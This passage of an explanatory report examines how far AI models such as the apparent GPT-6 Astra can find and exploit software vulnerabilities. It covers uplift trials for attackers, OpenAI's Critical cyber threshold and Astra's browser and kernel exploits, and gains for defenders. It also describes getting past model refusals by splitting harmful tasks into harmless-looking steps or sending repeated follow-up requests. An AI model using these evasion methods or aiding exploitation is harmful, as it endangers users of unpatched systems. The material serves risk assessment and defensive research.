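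Mozilla announced further changes on 29 October. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla plans to stagger some fixes according to the layer of defence they belong to. Fixes for the process that handles web pages and fixes for the sandbox around it would then be less likely to be public but not yet installed at the same time. An attacker who worked out one bug from its fix would have fewer clues to the other. In Epoch's test, however, GLM-5.3 found the missing bug for the newest releases without a published fix to work from.

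Mozilla also keeps some of the tests that accompany fixes private until the update ships. These tests can reveal how to trigger a bug, and ExploitGym used similar tests for V8 to learn this. Keeping them private probably does little harm to legitimate users. Keeping the fixes themselves private is harder for an open-source project because its contributors normally review changes in public.

Secrecy protects users only until the update is released. After that, an attacker can compare the old and new programs even without the source code, as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's Windows test. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on this, but expect them to get better at it. Once the update is out, protection depends on how quickly people install it. Anthropic considers Firefox close to the best case, because it downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart. Router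 firmware and phone operating systems often take weeks or months to update, according to KIberblick.

### Evidence of real attacks

Attackers exploit some bugs within hours of disclosure. A researcher at the security company Dream told Axios (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026) that his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit for a critical flaw in nine hours and use it against government customers. Digital Today, citing Google's M-Trends 2026 report, reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes.

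These cases show that the patch gap is dangerous, but they don't show that open-weight models are responsible. None of the accounts establishes that a model wrote the exploit or that the attacker had to get past memory protections. Some flaws can be exploited with one well-chosen request, and people have long been able to do that quickly.

The PHP bugs would be a better test because they do require an attack on protected memory. There were many scans and attempted attacks in the days after their disclosure, and one researcher recorded successful attacks on his honeypots (decoy servers). But Hacktron found no convincing public evidence of large-scale exploitation, and by 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not added either bug to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

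Hacktron suggests attackers may mostly have access to open models, which aren't yet good enough to write this exploit. It also points out that criminals risk prison and often have trouble making money from what they steal, so they may not attempt attacks they could carry out. The low number of known attacks fits either explanation. The count is also incomplete, because victims may not notice an attack, and those who do often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

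## What the scores say about people and risk

Benchmarks measure what a model can do on its own, but the risk from real attackers also depends on what the model adds to a particular person's abilities. Someone who already writes browser exploits may only save time, while a beginner may gain a new ability or may be unable to use what the model produces.

Researchers call this added ability uplift and measure it as the difference in results between people who have the model and similar people who don't. Organisations use the term inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such studies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it for help with harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. Those improvements differ from the uplift people get,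 because a new model can score much higher on a benchmark and still add little for people who can't direct it.

### Designing a trial of exploit writing

A sound study would assign people to the two groups at random. If participants chose their own group, the more skilled or more motivated might choose the model and make it look better than it is. Researchers should also randomise novices and experts separately, so that both groups have the same mix of novices and experts and the study can report uplift for each skill level.

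The control group would have the same resources as the other group, including the debugger, the internet and published write-ups, but not the model. Some of its members may secretly use a chatbot. Suppose 20% of people succeed without a model and 45% with one. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses one, the group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 25 percentage points to 20. The provider may also update the model during the study, so researchers need to fix the version in advance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and the solutions they describe include standard task libraries and test infrastructure that tracks versions.

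The tasks should be bugs that someone has already exploited privately, so that participants don't fail simply because a task is impossible. If some people attacked a bug with memory protections on and others attacked it with them off, the study could also show whether the model helps people bypass the protections or only helps with the earlier steps. Adding a group in which an agent works alone would show whether the person contributes anything.

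A time limit can make a faster method look like a new ability. If a model cuts an expert's work from three days to one, the expert would fail under a two-day limit without the model and succeed with it. Researchers can distinguish added speed from new ability by allowing more time and recording when each participant reaches each stage, such as triggering the bug, leaking an address, building a primitive and running code.

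Recording stages also makes the study more informative if almost nobody finishes. If none of 20 people completes an exploit, the true success rate could still be as high as about 17%. An automatic oracle should check each stage, because a plan can be convincing and still not produce a working exploit. Studies in biology have had this problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that earlier ones generally tested whether AI helped people develop hypothetical attack scenarios.

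### Twenty people per group

Small trials can produce uncertain estimates. In an invented example, four of 20 people exploit a bug without a model and nine of 20 do so with one. The measured uplift is 45% − 20% = 25 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20), or about 0.143. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 28 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +53 points. This result is consistent with the model making no difference, but also with it turning most failures into successes.

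With 100 people per group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 12 and 38 points. A study would need about 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 points at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the number to nearly 90. Separate results for novices and experts would require groups of that size for each, and few people are expert in browser or kernel exploitation.

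A crossover design, in which each person works both with and without the model, needs fewer participants. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of developers who patch vulnerabilities with a language model's help, uses this design and puts the number needed to detect a medium-sized effect at 60. In a study of exploit writing, though, people may learn a technique from the model in the first task and use it in the second.

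### The nearest trials

No published trial seems to have compared how people write exploits for memory-protected software with and without a model. The closest studies cover easier attacks or one part of writing an exploit.

AISI commissioned one of the larger studies, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three complete attack chains that involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The study's summary doesn't mention memory protections.

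Most of the measured uplift was not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and five points higher for participants with a technical background. If half the participants were novices, there were about 39 novices in each of the groups with and without AI. The margin of error could then be as large as 22 points, so the true effect for novices might be zero.

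Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave novices basic skills and the motivation to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These figures leave out everyone who failed, so they lose the benefit of random assignment. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, the figures understate the time it saved.

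These results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The participants had used models as chatbots and had up to eight hours, while the agent carried out the attacks itself. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to step in when a process hung.

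Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. They did not test this on novices, but the agent needed so little help that it is plausible. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target. A real attacker might have the same luck, but an attack on a fresh system would take more time and money than that run did.

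The finding doesn't extend to memory-protected software. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 lost all 15 of its successes when Wang and colleagues turned the protections on. A model can therefore enable a novice to solve the RAND challenges and still be of little use against a hardened browser.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, also studied beginners. "Script kiddies" are low-skilled attackers who traditionally rely on other people's programs. In 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, 38 novices got 0.88 steps further on average with code from mid-2025 models than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, also favored the code, but the result was not statistically significant. In that analysis, someone with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming someone without it, where 50% would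 mean no difference.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the skills behind memory exploits. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts worked out what two compiled programs did without seeing their source code. Each participant had a language model's help on one program, chosen at random. With that help, novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level, while experts gained little. False claims from the model harmed some experts' work, especially when they looked for vulnerabilities. Participants could read code but not run the programs, so the study covers only an early step in exploiting software without its source code.

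AI appeared to help novices most in these studies, but experienced teams most in a large competition. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event on Hack The Box in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted security challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained considerably from AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The organisers did not assign AI to teams at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways.

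AI agents could help novices most on some tasks and experts most on others. When an agent can finish a task alone, the user's skill hardly matters, so novices have the most to gain. When the agent gets stuck, a skilled user can recognise the mistake and redirect the agent. The models tested in these studies mostly got stuck on exploits for memory-protected targets, so experts probably benefited first.

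### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone has run a trial like the one described above. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability levels for severe risks and requires matching safeguards. It compares results from benchmarks and expert tests with each level's definition, then judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better tools or longer runs might reveal more.

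A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits of every severity level in many hardened, critical real-world systems, with no human intervention.
- It can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

Neither condition requires evidence of uplift. In biology, OpenAI's High level, which is below Critical, concerns whether a model can give novices meaningful help, and the company draws partly on laboratory studies with people. The Critical cyber level assumes the model does the technical work itself, so a trial with people would do little to show whether a model has reached it. Such a trial would still help show how many people could misuse the model.

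On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level. Astra's benchmark scores were part of the evidence, but most of those tests involve disclosed bugs in limited environments. For a more direct test, OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened, and told it to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. The model had the source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents that work on parts of a task). OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

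In the browser, Astra ran code outside the sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

The browser attack took 41 hours of elapsed time, or more than 2,600 hours of work if all 64 subagents worked throughout. OpenAI doesn't give the cost in its account of the test. Unlike in ExploitGym, Astra could choose which bugs to pursue, but it also had to find them.

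The two attacks are stronger evidence for the first condition than any benchmark score. But the condition requires success in "many" systems, and these tests covered two. The experts also made a small but useful contribution by noticing the missing browser protections and setting the follow-up task. OpenAI's accounts of the kernel attack differ. *Path to Astra* says the model combined multiple vulnerabilities, while the system card says it found several and used one to complete the exploit. OpenAI withholds the names and configurations of the products because some systems may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't judge how well protected the targets were.

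Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber abilities first. When OpenAI tested requests designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker who keeps trying may still find a request that Astra accepts, so OpenAI also relies on filters, monitoring and action against abusive accounts.

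### Irregular's assessment

Irregular grouped its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Some require a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one. The table shows the share each model solved.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra improved at every level below Elite, but it did not solve 70% of the medium challenges and 61% of the hard ones. The predictions of difficulty matched the models' results poorly. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

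The overall score also covers bugs unrelated to memory safety. On one up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. In another challenge, it exploited a memory bug in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI reports two successful attacks on targets it calls hardened. These results may not contradict each other, because the targets may have been different and the companies don't define "hardened" in a way that allows a comparison. Irregular also tested Astra without internet access, while OpenAI let it search the web. Still, the evidence that Astra can defeat the strongest protections comes only from OpenAI.

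Irregular worked with OpenAI on the assessment, which makes the results less independent than those of a test OpenAI had no part in. They support OpenAI's claim of a large improvement, but they are weaker evidence that the first Critical condition was met, because most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

### How much skill an attacker still needs

The main reason to think these models lower the skill an attacker needs is that they now do the part of the work that unskilled attackers had to rely on others for. Sperisen and colleagues expect unskilled people to be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. Dave Gerry, Bugcrowd's chief executive, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers are already building AI into their work and turning new flaws into exploits faster.

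Sceptics reply that a model's best result is a poor guide to what an attacker can count on. In the same article, Michael Price of VulnCheck doubted that models could exploit bugs reliably at scale, and expected them to get about 1% better each month or quarter and become really good in two to four years. Astra's jump from 14% to 63% on Irregular's easy challenges already makes that forecast look too slow. His concern about reliability has held up better, since Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once in Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, but its average success rate was 59%.

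Models have improved less at other parts of an attack than at writing exploits. Astra succeeded in 52% of Irregular's evasion tests, and Sol in 51%. An attacker who gets a working exploit from a model may therefore still be caught. In most tests, nobody is watching for the attack or responding to it. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future evaluations need active defenders, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

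Adapting an exploit to a real target can also require judgement. OpenAI's experts noticed that Astra's first browser target was not the version people use, which a novice might have missed. This skill could matter for some time, because an attacker has to know whether an exploit that works in the laboratory will also work on the victim's machine.

Restricted access is a weaker obstacle. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests, so refusals slowed people down without necessarily stopping them. Che and colleagues found that mid-2025 models rarely refused when someone divided a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Safeguards have improved since then, but attackers can also avoid them by using open-weight models.

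Overall, the evidence suggests that attackers need less skill, most clearly for unpatched systems with weak protections. For hardened browsers and kernels, expertise probably still helps people choose targets, check results and turn an exploit into a usable attack, though nobody has measured how much.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the ability to write exploits to decide which bugs to fix first. Most organisations have more reported flaws than they can handle, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous. Gerry of Bugcrowd argued in Infosecurity Magazine that finding more bugs only adds noise unless companies can automatically identify those that matter and fix them almost immediately. Bugcrowd plans tools for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

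A model's failed attempt to exploit a bug is much less useful than a successful one for deciding what to fix. By September, OpenAI's models had solved many ExploitGym tasks that no agent had solved in May, so a company that had treated the bugs in those unsolved tasks as harmless would have been wrong about many of them.

Models can also help fix security flaws. After the browser and kernel tests, OpenAI had Astra write vulnerability reports and patches for the flaws it had found, then disclosed them to the developers. AISI used several leading models to search a test version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and in two weeks its staff found and fixed several real problems.

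The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar pilot run by the UK government. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that departments fixed all the critical vulnerabilities the pilot uncovered. People still had to confirm the findings, set priorities and manage the repairs. Officials concluded that fitting AI into existing security work mattered more than the choice of model. The AISI exercise and the government pilot show that models can help defenders, but neither seems to have had a comparison group working without AI, so they don't measure uplift.

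*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compares attack and defence in 23 contests between AI agents. Defenders patched a vulnerability in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3%. The defenders' lead disappeared under more realistic conditions. They succeeded in 23.9% of cases when the patched service also had to keep running, and in 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion.

The study reports no significant difference between attack and defence under those conditions, but that doesn't show the two sides were equal. The percentages are consistent with 46 attempts on each side. With a sample that small, the observed gap between 28.3% for attack and 15.2% for defence means the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 percentage points in attackers' favour to about four in defenders' favour.

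Costs may also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best AI for everything they must protect, while attackers can still afford to use it on one part. This disadvantage is greatest for an organisation that must secure many different systems itself. A browser developer can spread the cost of finding and fixing a bug over all its users, who are protected once they install the update. Organisations with old equipment that no longer receives updates face the same improved attackers without this protection.
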